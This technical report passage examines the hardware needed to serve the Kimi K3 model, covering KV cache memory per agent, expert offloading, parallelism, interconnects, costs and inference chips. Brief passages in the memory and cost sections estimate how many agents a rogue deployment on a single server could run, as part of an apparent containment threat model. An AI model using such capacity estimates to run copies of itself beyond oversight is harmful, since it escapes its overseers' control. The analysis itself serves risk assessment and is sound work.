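FluxMoE keeps attention and the other always-used parts in GPU memory as usual. It also sets aside two work areas, each large enough for one layer's experts. While the GPU computes with the experts in one area, the software loads the next layer's experts into the other. It does not have to predict which experts the router will choose, because it loads all of them.

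FluxMoE keeps most experts compressed in GPU memory and can store the rest in the server's ordinary memory. In the 16-bit format of the models tested, some of each weight's bits record its rough size, and a few patterns of these bits are very common. FluxMoE gives those patterns shorter codes, which saves about 32% of the experts' memory without changing any weight. Loading experts from ordinary memory is slower, because the connection to the GPU carries at most 32 to 64 GB per second on the test machines, while the GPUs can decompress about 400 GB per second.

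The largest gain came with GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H20 chips. The uncompressed weights left only 29 GB for the cache and other data. Compression freed roughly 200 GB more, and with 256 long requests the system produced 7.2 times as many tokens per second as vLLM. All the experts were still in GPU memory in this test, so the gain came from compression alone.

A test on Mixtral, a smaller model, combined both methods. Mixtral's weights take up 94 GB, but the two GPUs had only 87 GB available. With an eighth of the expert weights in ordinary memory and the rest compressed, the model ran 4.3 times as fast as with KTransformers, a program that does some of the experts' computation on the server's main processor. However, the GPUs waited about 7 milliseconds per layer for expert weights to arrive.

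FluxMoE can also make a system slower. With Qwen3-Next and only 32 requests, it ran at about 70% of vLLM's speed, because the cache already had enough room and decompression added work without any benefit. vLLM also fixes the cache's size at startup, so the prototype cannot enlarge it while running.

Kimi K3 would probably gain less from compression, since its experts already use a 4-bit format, which leaves far fewer bits to save. Moving an eighth of them to ordinary memory would free about 180 GB. A server of eight B200s is about 20 GB too small for the whole model, but on paper this would make it fit, even with about 30 GB set aside for the two work areas. With a large batch, however, the server would have to copy those 180 GB back to the GPUs at every step. At 64 GB per second for each of the eight chips, this takes 0.35 seconds, so each user would get at most about three tokens per second.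 That is too slow for most chats but could be acceptable for work that nobody is waiting for, such as generating training data, one of the uses Liu and colleagues have in mind.

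## The memory each running agent adds

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB of memory whether the model is working on one task or a hundred. Each running agent also needs its own KV cache, which holds the keys and values of its earlier tokens. The cache grows as the agent reads and writes, so its size largely determines how many agents one set of chips can run.

### What a cache costs per token

An attention layer usually computes several keys and values per token in parallel, in units called heads. In standard attention, one agent's cache takes

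bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the example of a model like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number. Each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of memory. The first 2 covers the key and the value, and the head size is how many numbers each of them contains. A hundred agents with 32,000 tokens each need about 1 TB, more than seven times as much as the model's weights.

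That model already saves memory by having eight attention heads share each key and value, which older models did not do. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of Llama 3 70B at 0.33 MB per token, compared with 0.82 MB for Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model without this sharing.

The chips reread the whole cache for every new token, so the total amount of data read grows faster than the cache itself. Li, Wang and Chen calculate that the 70B model would read a total of about 1.5 million GB from the cache to write 32,000 tokens after a 128,000-token prompt.

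Kimi K3 uses a more compact design from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention. Each layer stores one compressed list of numbers per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all its heads. It also stores a short extra key that all the heads share. The formula becomes

bytes = layers × (compressed size + extra key size) × bytes per number × tokens

There is no factor of 2 because keys and values come from the same list. The software doesn't have to unpack that list. Recovering a key means multiplying the list by a fixed grid of weights, and the software can apply that grid to the new token's side of the comparison instead. *KV-LTM* (2026) points out that the saving depends on doing this, because a program that unpacks the keys and values and stores the results needs far more memory. By the paper's formula, it would need about 53 times as much for Kimi K3.

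### Kimi K3's two kinds of memory

Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have a cache that grows with each token. According to the configuration file that SemiAnalysis quotes, each of these layers stores 512 compressed numbers and 64 extra ones per token. At two bytes each, that is 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, which matches the figure from NVIDIA's researchers in *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A million tokens take 27.6 GB, and the model's full window of 1,048,576 tokens takes 29.0 GB. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives about 26 GB because it leaves out the 64 extra numbers.

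The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Instead of a growing list, each head has a single grid of 128 by 128 numbers, its state, which it overwrites at every token. SGLang's developers explain the update in detail. In outline, it has three steps:

1. The layer shrinks the old contents of the grid slightly, by a different factor for each row, so that old information fades.
2. It multiplies the grid by the new token's key. The result, *r*, is the value the grid currently holds for that key.
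3. It compares *r* with the new token's value, *v*, and changes the grid so that the same key now gives (1 − *β*) × *r* + *β* × *v*. The model chooses *β*, a number between 0 and 1, for each token.

Suppose someone in a text lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Simpler kinds of linear attention, the family KDA belongs to, only add to the grid, so a later lookup gives a blend of the two cities. If the grid holds 1 for some key and the new value is 4, adding gives 5. KDA gives 4 when *β* is 1, and 2.5 when *β* is 0.5.

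A grid of this size can hold at most 128 associations without interference, far fewer than a long document contains. Moonshot therefore kept full attention in about every fourth layer, where the model can still look up any earlier token exactly. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's earlier experiments with a smaller model, Kimi Linear, three KDA layers to one full-attention layer gave the best balance.

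With 96 heads per layer, the KDA state comes to 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 = 108.5 million numbers. At four bytes each, it takes 434 MB, however long the context is. The running code agrees: LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives the state as about 54 MB on each of eight chips, or 432 MB in total. (KDA layers also hold a small buffer of the last few tokens, which adds a few percent.)

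The table shows how much memory each part of the design saves for a context of a million tokens, if each number in the growing cache takes two bytes.

| Attention design | Memory per agent |
|---|---|
| Standard attention in all 93 layers, 96 heads | 4,600 GB |
| Latent attention in all 93 layers | 107 GB |
| Latent attention in 24 layers, KDA in 69 (Kimi K3) | 28 GB |

Short contexts benefit less. Below about 16,000 tokens, the KDA state takes more memory than the growing cache.

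### How many agents fit

Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up all but about 744 GB. How many agents fit in the remaining memory depends on whether each chip stores part of the cache or a full copy.

The full copies result from tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing the work in which each chip handles some of the heads. In standard attention, each chip then needs only its own heads' keys and values, but in Kimi K3's latent attention, all the heads use the same compressed list, so every chip needs all of it. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, offers an alternative that divides the cache by token. With eight chips, each one stores the cache entries for every eighth token and computes attention over only those tokens, and the chips then combine their partial results into the exact answer. The KDA state has separate grids for each head, so the chips can divide it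 under either method.

The next table shows how many agents would fit if the software needed no other memory. With a divided cache, a million-token agent takes 28.1 GB in total and a 100,000-token agent takes 3.2 GB. The rack is a GB300 NVL72, which has 20.7 TB of GPU memory.

| Hardware | Tokens per agent | Agents, cache divided | Agents, full copy on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, one instance | 1,000,000 | 26 | 3 |
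| 8 B300s, one instance | 100,000 | 232 | 32 |
| Rack, one instance | 1,000,000 | 682 | 9 |
| Rack, one instance | 100,000 | 5,994 | 96 |
| Rack, nine instances | 1,000,000 | 234 | 27 |
| Rack, nine instances | 100,000 | 2,088 | 288 |

If an instance divides each agent's cache among its chips, one 72-chip instance holds almost three times as many agents as nine eight-chip instances combined, because the rack stores the weights once instead of nine times. If every chip in an instance keeps a full copy of the cache, the nine small instances hold more agents, because each agent's cache takes up memory on eight chips rather than 72.

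Real systems hold fewer agents than this simple calculation gives. On eight chips of this type, LMSYS had room for 1.5 million tokens with full copies of the cache, enough for one agent with a million tokens instead of three. With a divided cache it had room for 12.2 million, enough for twelve such agents instead of 26. If the cache used two bytes per number, it had about 42 GB on each chip, less than half of the 93 GB in the simple calculation. Much of the rest goes to KDA states, intermediate results and the parts of the model that every chip has to copy. SGLang also reserves at least four state slots, or 1.7 GB, for each running agent to save earlier states. That alone would cut the number of shorter agents on one server from 232 to 165.

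Chen and colleagues report that a B300 server has room for 3.25 million tokens in its cache. Storing full copies of the cache at two bytes per number would take 90 GB on each chip, which is about all the memory left after loading the weights. Their system therefore probably used one byte per number.

Agents that fit in memory may still run slowly. If 26 agents, each with a million tokens of context, were all writing at once, the chips would have to read about 720 GB of cache at every step, in addition to roughly 650 GB of weights. But agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply, and while an agent waits, its cache takes up memory but doesn't have to be read.

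### Storing shared text once

An agent's context grows a little with each turn. Chen and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on recordings of their company's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session had 65 turns, and in the median turn the model received 142,000 tokens and returned 444. Nearly all of the tokens it received had also been in the previous turn.

Prefix caching takes advantage of this by keeping the cache after each turn. When the next prompt arrives, the software finds the longest stored text that matches the prompt from the beginning, and the model processes only what follows. Moonshot reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work on its own service come from the cache, and it charges $0.30 per million for them instead of $3.00. At exactly 90%, the average input price is $0.57 per million, a saving of 81%.

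For a single agent, prefix caching mainly saves computation. It also saves memory when many agents begin with the same text, such as long instructions or the files of a software project, because one stored copy serves them all. If a hundred agents have 100,000 tokens each and the first 80,000 are identical, separate caches would take 276 GB, but storing the common part once reduces this to 58 GB. The agents' KDA states add 43 GB in both cases, since each agent overwrites its own.

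Those states also make prefix caching harder. With full attention, the software can reuse the first 80,000 tokens of a stored cache and ignore the rest. A KDA state has no separate entries for individual tokens, so the software can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the state there. Saving a copy at every token of a million-token context would take 434 TB.

vLLM therefore saves states only at selected points. It always saves one at the end of a prompt, where the agent's next turn is likely to pick up, and an operator can add more at regular intervals. One every 32,000 tokens would add about 14 GB to a million-token context, half as much again as the cache itself. vLLM can also wait until it has seen the same opening text twice before it saves a state there, which avoids spending memory on texts that never recur.

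### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Rounding the numbers in the cache saves memory, just as it does for the weights. Storing each number in one byte cuts Kimi K3's cache from 27,648 to 13,824 bytes per token. Ni and colleagues reduced it to 9,072 bytes with NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format.

Their first attempt simply rounded everything to 4 bits. Kimi K3's average score on nine tests fell from 80.3% to 63.8%, and its score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, fell from 58% to 2%. Most of the error came from the 64 extra numbers in each layer, some of which are far larger than the rest. To correct this, the researchers stored the rounding error of these 64 numbers as a second set of 4-bit numbers. They also left the last two full-attention layers at 8 bits. With both changes, the average returned to 80.3%, the same as with the 16-bit cache.

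On the eight B300s, a 4-bit cache would raise the theoretical number of million-token agents from 26 to 78 with a divided cache, or from 3 to 10 with full copies. Ni and colleagues measured the effect on speed by replaying recorded Claude Code sessions on newer Rubin chips. With 128 Kimi K3 sessions open and the same amount of memory for the cache, 94.4% of input tokens were already in the 4-bit cache, compared with 90.8% for the 8-bit cache. Nine out of ten requests got their first token within 5.2 seconds with the 4-bit cache, compared with 11 seconds with the 8-bit cache.

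A few percentage points matter this much because the system must process every token missing from the cache again. The effect was larger with DeepSeek-R1, an older model whose cache takes two and a half times as much memory per token. With 48 sessions, the share of tokens found in the cache rose from 77% to 87%, and the corresponding wait fell from 108 seconds to 31.

### Moving idle caches to slower memory

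When fast memory fills up, the software deletes old caches to make room for new ones. If it deletes caches that agents are about to need, most of the system's work goes into rebuilding them. Chen and colleagues saw this on the B300 server when they ran more than eight sessions at a time. The share of tokens found in the cache fell below 10%, although 95% was possible. Space for 3.25 million tokens would hold 22 sessions of the median length, 142,000 tokens, so longer sessions and saved KDA states probably took up much of it.

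A server can instead move idle caches to its ordinary memory, and from there to disk. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to an earlier Moonshot model, describes a tested setup that gives four B300 chips 1.29 TB of ordinary memory for caches, more than their combined 1.15 TB of fast memory. LMCache, a program that manages such transfers, has run Kimi K3 on eight AMD chips with 1.8 TB set aside, enough for the 16-bit caches of 64 idle agents with a million tokens each.

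Reloading a paused agent's cache is quick. At 64 GB per second for each chip, eight chips could load their shares of a 28 GB cache in about 0.05 seconds. An SSD that reads 5 GB per second would take about six seconds, which is a negligible delay after an hour spent waiting for someone's reply.

Offloading caches to ordinary memory helps much less when all the agents are active at once, because the chips need the agents' caches at every step. LMSYS replayed coding sessions on eight chips that could also use ordinary memory. Output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions when every chip held a full copy of the cache, but when the cache was divided among the chips, output was still rising at 48 sessions, where it totaled 541 tokens per second.

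An operator can also delete the cache and keep only the text, since a new prefill pass can rebuild the cache from it. A million tokens take about 3 MB as text, roughly 1/9,000 the size of the cache.

### When the agents need more memory than the model

Altogether, an instance of Kimi K3 with a divided 16-bit cache needs about

memory in GB = 1,560 + agents × (0.43 + 27.6 × tokens per agent in millions)

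The 1,560 GB is fixed, and the operator needs it before the first agent starts. The rest is the memory each agent adds, before any savings from shared text.

Agents use more memory than the weights once there are 56 of them with a million tokens each, or 488 with 100,000 tokens each. This can't happen on one server of eight B300s, because the weights take up two-thirds of its memory. In a full rack running a single instance of the model, the weights take up less than 8% of the memory, and almost all the rest is available for agents. If each of eight chips keeps a full copy of the cache, a million-token agent needs 222 GB instead of 28 GB, and eight such agents use more memory than the weights.

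The large fixed memory requirement supports the containment claim only for the first agent. A single Kimi K3 agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs 1,563 GB of fast memory, but a second agent adds only 3.2 GB. The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of agents, because a rogue deployment with one server could in theory run 232 such agents, or more than 500 with a 4-bit cache.

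## Why the chips must be tightly connected

Eight B300s can hold the weights of Kimi K3, though Moonshot recommends running it on systems that link 64 or more accelerators. The extra chips make each token cheaper, but only if their links can keep up with the data the chips exchange in every layer. How engineers divide the model among the chips determines what data crosses the links and how often.

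### Three ways to divide a model

Tensor parallelism divides the work within each layer. With eight chips, each chip handles 12 of Kimi K3's 96 attention heads and an eighth of every expert. The output for each token is a list of 7,168 numbers. Each number is a sum, and each chip computes only part of it, so the chips must add their eight lists of partial sums and give every chip the total. This operation is called an all-reduce. vLLM's developers explain that in the simplest version, it happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the experts. One list takes 14 KB at two bytes per number. Over 93 layers, each token needs 186 all-reduces, and each chip contributes about 2.7 MB in total.

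Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different chips. With 64 chips, each would hold 14 of a layer's 896 experts. The chips send the token's compressed list of 3,584 numbers to each of its 16 experts, and 16 lists of the same length come back. At two bytes per number, this is 229 KB per layer, or 21 MB over the 92 layers that have experts. The real figure is somewhat lower, because some of the 16 experts may share a chip and the software can send the numbers in fewer bits.

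The total of 21 MB is about the same as for tensor parallelism, where eight chips contribute 2.7 MB each, but expert parallelism spreads it better. In an all-reduce, every chip must contribute a list for every user's token, so adding chips does not reduce the traffic on each one. With expert parallelism, each chip can send only its own users' tokens, which is about 0.33 MB per chip when the total is divided among 64 chips.

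Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. With eight chips, each holds roughly 12 consecutive layers, and a token's list crosses from one chip to the next only seven times. Kimi K3's later layers also use saved results from up to eight earlier blocks of layers, so those lists have to cross too, but the total stays below 1 MB. However, a token passes through the chips one after another, so with a single user, seven of the eight chips are idle at any moment.

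| Method | What crosses the links | Exchanges per token | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | Partial sums from every chip | 186 | 2.7 MB from each chip |
| Expert parallelism, 64 chips | The token's list to 16 experts, and their results | 184 | Up to 21 MB in total |
| Pipeline parallelism, 8 chips | The finished output of about 12 layers | 7 | Less than 1 MB in total |

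### What the delays add up to

The next table gives estimates of how long one token's exchanges take over three kinds of link. The assumed delay per exchange is 5 microseconds over NVLink, 25 microseconds over a good data-center network and 20 milliseconds over the internet. The internet figure is the time light needs to travel 4,000 km through glass fiber, roughly the distance across the United States. The estimates also include the time to send the data, at 900, 100 and 0.125 GB per second respectively. The pipeline column includes an eighth trip to return the new token to the first chip.

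| Link | Tensor parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds |
| Data-center network | 4.7 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Internet, coast to coast | 3.7 seconds | 0.17 seconds |

With tensor parallelism, nearly all of this time is delay. Sending 2.7 MB takes only 0.02 seconds even over the internet connection, so more bandwidth would barely help. vLLM generates a token for a single user about every 9 milliseconds on eight GB300 chips joined by NVLink. By this estimate, connecting the chips over a data-center network would raise that to about 13 milliseconds, and connecting them over the internet would raise it to almost 4 seconds. Projects that spread a model over the internet therefore usually divide it by layer.

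LMSYS made Kimi K3 faster by saving a few microseconds on each all-reduce. Its engineers rewrote the operation so that the switches between the chips do some of the adding, and merged two small calculations into it. These changes raised the speed for one user from 74.5 to 84.3 tokens per second, saving 1.6 milliseconds per token, or about 8 microseconds for each of the 186 all-reduces. They found that each microsecond saved in an all-reduce shortens the whole step by a microsecond, because every chip is waiting for it, while most of the time saved in work that overlaps with other work doesn't shorten the step.

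On slower links, communication can take up most of the time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) simulated 32 chips processing 4,096 tokens at once with four mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K3. Communication that the chips could not overlap with computation took 90 to 96% of the time. A setup with tensor-parallel groups of 16 chips took about four times as long as one with groups of two, which relied mainly on expert parallelism. The simulated servers send data through PCIe switches, which are slower than NVLink, so a modern rack would spend a smaller share of its time communicating. The simulation also assumes that all of Kimi K3's traffic uses the compressed list of 3,584 numbers, which understates how much data tensor parallelism has to move.

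Operators therefore use tensor parallelism, the most demanding method, only where the links are fastest. NVIDIA's setup for 32 H200s uses it within each eight-chip server and runs a pipeline across the four servers. Lambda, a cloud company, runs Kimi K3 the same way on two B200 servers. With 32 requests at once, each user got a token about every 103 milliseconds, or roughly ten per second.

Pipelines work better for prefill. LMSYS's software cuts a long prompt into chunks, so one chip can work on the second chunk while the next chip works on the first. The chips send their results while they compute the next chunk, so 91% of the transfer time overlaps with computation. With many requests, eight GB300 chips arranged this way processed up to 1.7 times as much input as the same chips with a combination of tensor and expert parallelism. The software then hands the request to a second group of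 chips for decode, where a pipeline would make the user wait. In its most efficient setup, the system processed a combined 2,633 input and output tokens per second per chip.

### One user on 16 chips

Adding chips does little to speed up a model for a single user. vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s and 118 on 16, a gain of 6%. Eight of these chips take about 9 milliseconds to generate a token, including about 2.2 milliseconds to read the 140 GB of weights it needs. Most of the remaining time goes to synchronizing the chips and starting hundreds of small calculations. Sixteen chips can save at most half of the reading time, and they have to coordinate twice as many partial results.

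Speculative decoding helps far more. A small draft model called DSpark guesses the next seven tokens, and Kimi K3 checks all of them in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. Each pass yields about 4.7 tokens on code and other predictable text, compared with 2.6 on creative writing. With this method, one user got 331 tokens per second on predictable text with eight chips and 370 with 16.

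This speed is expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that a large cloud company that owns its GB300s spends $2.31 per chip-hour, so 16 chips cost about $37 an hour. Serving one user at 370 tokens per second would cost $28 per million output tokens, or $87 without speculative decoding. When NVIDIA tested the same number of chips with 24 coding sessions, each chip produced 62.2 output tokens per second, which works out to about $10 per million. Each user still got 58 tokens per second, much faster than most people read.

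### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot's explanation is one sentence long: inference is more efficient when more chips share fast links. The weight sizes from earlier sections show why.

On eight B300s, each chip holds about 195 GB of Kimi K3's weights. When the batch is large enough to use every expert, each chip must read all of those weights at every step. At 8 TB per second, this takes 24 milliseconds, which limits the system to about 41 steps per second.

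With 64 chips, an operator can spread the experts over all of them and divide the rest of the model among groups of eight. Each chip then holds about 37 GB and can read it in 4.6 milliseconds. With the same number of users per chip, 64 chips could do about five times as many steps per second as eight. They would also have more memory left for users' caches.

The comparison leaves out the time the chips spend communicating, which depends on the speed of the links between them. Suppose each of the 64 chips serves 32 users. At 21 MB per token, each chip has to send about 675 MB at every step. This takes 0.75 milliseconds over NVLink, a small addition to the 4.6 milliseconds already counted. Over a data-center network at 100 GB per second, it takes 6.8 milliseconds, which is longer than reading the weights. Much of the gain from using more chips would be lost, even before counting the delay on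 each exchange.

Shan and colleagues saw this effect with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A GB300 rack can keep all the traffic between experts on NVLink, while experts spread over several eight-chip servers have to communicate over the slower InfiniBand network. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in their GB300 results to a new chip arrangement that spread the experts over 16 chips instead of eight during decode and assigned more chips to prefill.

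Moonshot recommends 64 chips for busy services but published no measurements showing that efficiency jumps at that number. NVIDIA's ready-made setups for Kimi K3 use between 16 and 48 chips. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, written by a company that runs the model for customers, notes that the smallest useful production setups are larger than the smallest machines that can serve the model.

### Scale-up domains in late 2026

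To follow Moonshot's advice, an operator needs a scale-up domain of at least 64 chips, so NVIDIA's eight-chip servers are far too small. The table lists the main systems, using their makers' specifications. Link speeds are totals for both directions. NVIDIA has given two figures for Vera Rubin's link speed, 3 TB/s and the 3.6 TB/s listed here.

| System | Chips | Memory | Link speed per chip | Status |
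|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 server | 8 | 2.3 TB | 1.8 TB/s | Shipping |
| AMD MI355X server | 8 | 2.3 TB | 1.1 TB/s | Shipping |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.8 TB/s | Shipping |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.6 TB/s | Shipping |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 TB | 3.6 TB/s | Small numbers expected in late 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 0.8 TB/s | Shipping |
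| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 332 TB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced in April 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1,152 TB | 2 TB/s | Planned for late 2026 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 1.2 TB/s | In use |

Comparing the systems by number of chips can be misleading, because they connect their chips differently. In an NVIDIA rack, switches connect every chip to every other, so any two chips can exchange data at full speed. An Ironwood chip has direct links to only six neighbors, and data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This layout suits training, where chips exchange data in a regular pattern, better than expert parallelism, where a token's experts could be on any chip. Google usually assigns a model a small part of a pod.

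Huawei links many weaker chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system fills 16 cabinets, 12 for the chips and 4 for switches. It uses optical cables because copper cannot carry such fast signals far enough.

AMD's Helios rack, which uses its new MI455X chip, would be the closest rival to NVIDIA's racks, with about 50% more memory. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, real production will come in 2027. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) wrote in *AgentX* in August that they expected to test Helios and Google's TPUs before the end of the year.

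Estimates of how much Vera Rubin improves on its predecessors vary widely. In July, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported 5 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack, using early samples and the older model DeepSeek R1. CoreWeave advertises 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the GB300 rack's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on its own tests, which SemiAnalysis had yet to review. That figure applies when each user gets 160 tokens per second. The GB300 rack can serve few users at that speed, which makes the ratio large, so operators that accept slower output should expect a smaller gain.

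### What Kimi K3 costs on servers and racks

The most detailed public measurements come from InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions on different systems. The next table shows its results for Kimi K3 as of mid-November 2026. The hourly cost per chip is almost the same for the B300 ($2.26) and the GB300 ($2.31), so the difference in cost per token comes almost entirely from throughput.

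| Speed for each user | B300 server, cost per million tokens | GB300 rack, cost per million tokens | Sessions at once, server | Sessions at once, rack system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 tokens per second | $0.14 | $0.036 | about 7 | about 171 |
| 119 tokens per second | $0.19 | $0.058 | about 4 | about 43 |
| 161 tokens per second | $0.30 | $0.065 | about 1 | about 33 |

These costs look tiny because they count input as well as output, and most of the input comes from the cache. Seven sessions at 76 tokens per second each produce at most 532 output tokens per second. The server processes about 37,000 tokens per second in total, so nearly 99% of them are input. The figures are useful for comparing systems but not for estimating the price of a written answer.

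By these figures, the rack is about four times as cost-effective, but some of that gap comes from newer software. The B300 results match those in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, from mid-August, while the GB300 results have improved since then. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reported 8,047 tokens per second per chip for the GB300 rack and 6,083 for the B300 server, a lead of only 32%. Each user got 50 tokens per second in that comparison. In SemiAnalysis' later *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, better software had more than doubled the rack's output, to 19,064 tokens per second per chip, at a higher speed for each user. Similar work on the B300 might narrow the gap again.

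The August ranking also includes two systems with nearly the same chip. The GB200 rack produced 4,579 tokens per second per chip, 15% more than the 3,976 produced by B200 servers. The B200 system came fairly close even though it had to divide the model between servers. Large scale-up domains can make the model cheaper to serve, but it took months of programming to take advantage of them.

Small servers are cheaper for some uses. AMD's eight-chip MI355X server, running AMD's own software, delivered more performance per dollar than the GB300 rack when requests took 40 to 60 seconds to finish, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. Model size also affects which is cheaper. Quilici and colleagues found that B200 and B300 servers beat the racks on cost at every speed with MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters. The best setup divided the model between two chips, so there was little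 communication for a rack to speed up.

Kimi K3 costs far more to run on older chips. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $4.85 per million tokens on the H200, compared with $0.054 on the GB300 rack at 107 tokens per second for each user. Software accounts for part of this 90-fold difference. According to SemiAnalysis, nobody has yet written the specialized code that the H200's generation of chips would need to run Kimi K3 well.

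### Holding a model and serving it economically

In NVIDIA's tests, two systems with enough memory to hold Kimi K3 differed widely in how many users they could serve. The 32 H200s have 4.5 TB of memory, almost three times what the model's weights need, but they ran only four coding sessions at about 40 tokens per second each. Sixteen GB300s, with about the same total memory, ran 24 sessions at 58 tokens per second. The GB300s also used speculative decoding, which the H200s did not. A company that used the H200s to compete with one that used GB300s would lose money on nearly every customer.

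A server with eight B300s costs up to four times as much per token as a rack, so companies selling access to a model tend to move to large, tightly connected systems. Someone who needs only a few agents doesn't need such a system. At SemiAnalysis's retail price of $3 per chip-hour, the eight-chip server rents for $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. In the InferenceX tests, such a server ran seven Kimi K3 sessions at 76 tokens per second each. The higher cost per token would not stop a rogue deployment that had the money, or access to a server that someone else was paying for.

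## Chips designed for inference

The same GPU can train a model or run one, and it can do both prefill and decode. Chips designed for inference give up some of this flexibility to produce tokens faster or more cheaply, and this changes how much hardware a model needs. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights in memory would take six of Google's newest inference chips, or almost 6,800 of the first chips from Groq, an American startup.

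### Weights in on-chip memory

During decode, a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from HBM. Cerebras and Groq avoid this by keeping the weights in SRAM, a kind of memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but each bit usually takes six transistors instead of one, so a chip has room for very little of it.

Cerebras compensates by making a single chip from most of a silicon wafer, a disc 30 cm across that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. This chip, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the company's latest system, the CS-4, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Its memory is roughly 2,000 times as fast as a Rubin GPU's, but the capacity is still 44 GB. *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* (The Next Web) reports that a new wafer is due in 2027.

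Simple division gives 36 wafers for Kimi K3's weights. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, works through the same example and arrives at 59, because the wafers also need room for the KV cache:

1. At 4 bits per parameter, each of the model's 93 layers takes about 16 GB.
2. The 69 KDA layers use little memory besides their weights, so two of them fit on one wafer. They need 35 wafers.
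3. Each of the 24 full-attention layers gets a wafer to itself, which leaves 28 GB for its growing cache.

Chieng assumes requests of 256,000 tokens and one byte per number in the cache. Each request then takes about 147 MB on each full-attention wafer, so the wafers can hold about 190 requests at once. In theory, a single server of eight B300s can hold about the same number if it also uses one byte per number and divides the cache among its chips. The 59 wafers run the model much faster than the server does, but they can't handle more requests at once.

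They also need far more power than a B300 server, which draws 14.5 kilowatts. The previous system, the CS-3, has one wafer and draws 23 kilowatts, so 59 of them would draw about 1.4 megawatts. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers and draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, so 20 racks would draw about 2.6 megawatts. The difference in energy per token is much smaller, because the wafers produce far more tokens per second.

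Xie and colleagues similarly estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs a minimum of about 20 systems, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40 systems would cost over $20 million and draw 1 megawatt. At the same price per wafer, a 59-wafer system for Kimi K3 would cost about $30 million.

The links between wafers are slow compared with NVLink. A CS-4 wafer can send and receive 0.3 TB per second, which Xie and colleagues consider too little to spread a layer's experts over several wafers. Cerebras therefore runs the model as a pipeline, with one or two layers on each wafer. Each hop takes about 2 microseconds, so the hops across all 59 wafers add only about 0.12 milliseconds per token. With enough users, every wafer can work on a different request at the same time.

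Chieng uses Kimi K3 as an example, but the largest open-weight model that Cerebras has publicly run is probably Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Cerebras began offering it to companies in May (Cerebras, 2026), and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud, which used GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also runs on Cerebras systems, but its size is not public. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to offer it there with a context of 256,000 tokens instead of a million, to save memory.

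Cerebras says large CS-4 clusters will be able to run models with more than 50 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take about 600 wafers, or roughly 200 racks drawing 26 megawatts. Customers can use the company's cloud or install its systems on their own premises.

### What became of NVIDIA's deal with Groq

Groq's first chip had about 0.23 GB of SRAM. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced a $17 billion deal with the company, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), though some other reports put it at $20 billion. NVIDIA received a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. Groq still operates independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.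 Soon after the announcement, the Justice Department began investigating whether NVIDIA had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and the investigation was still open in September 2026.

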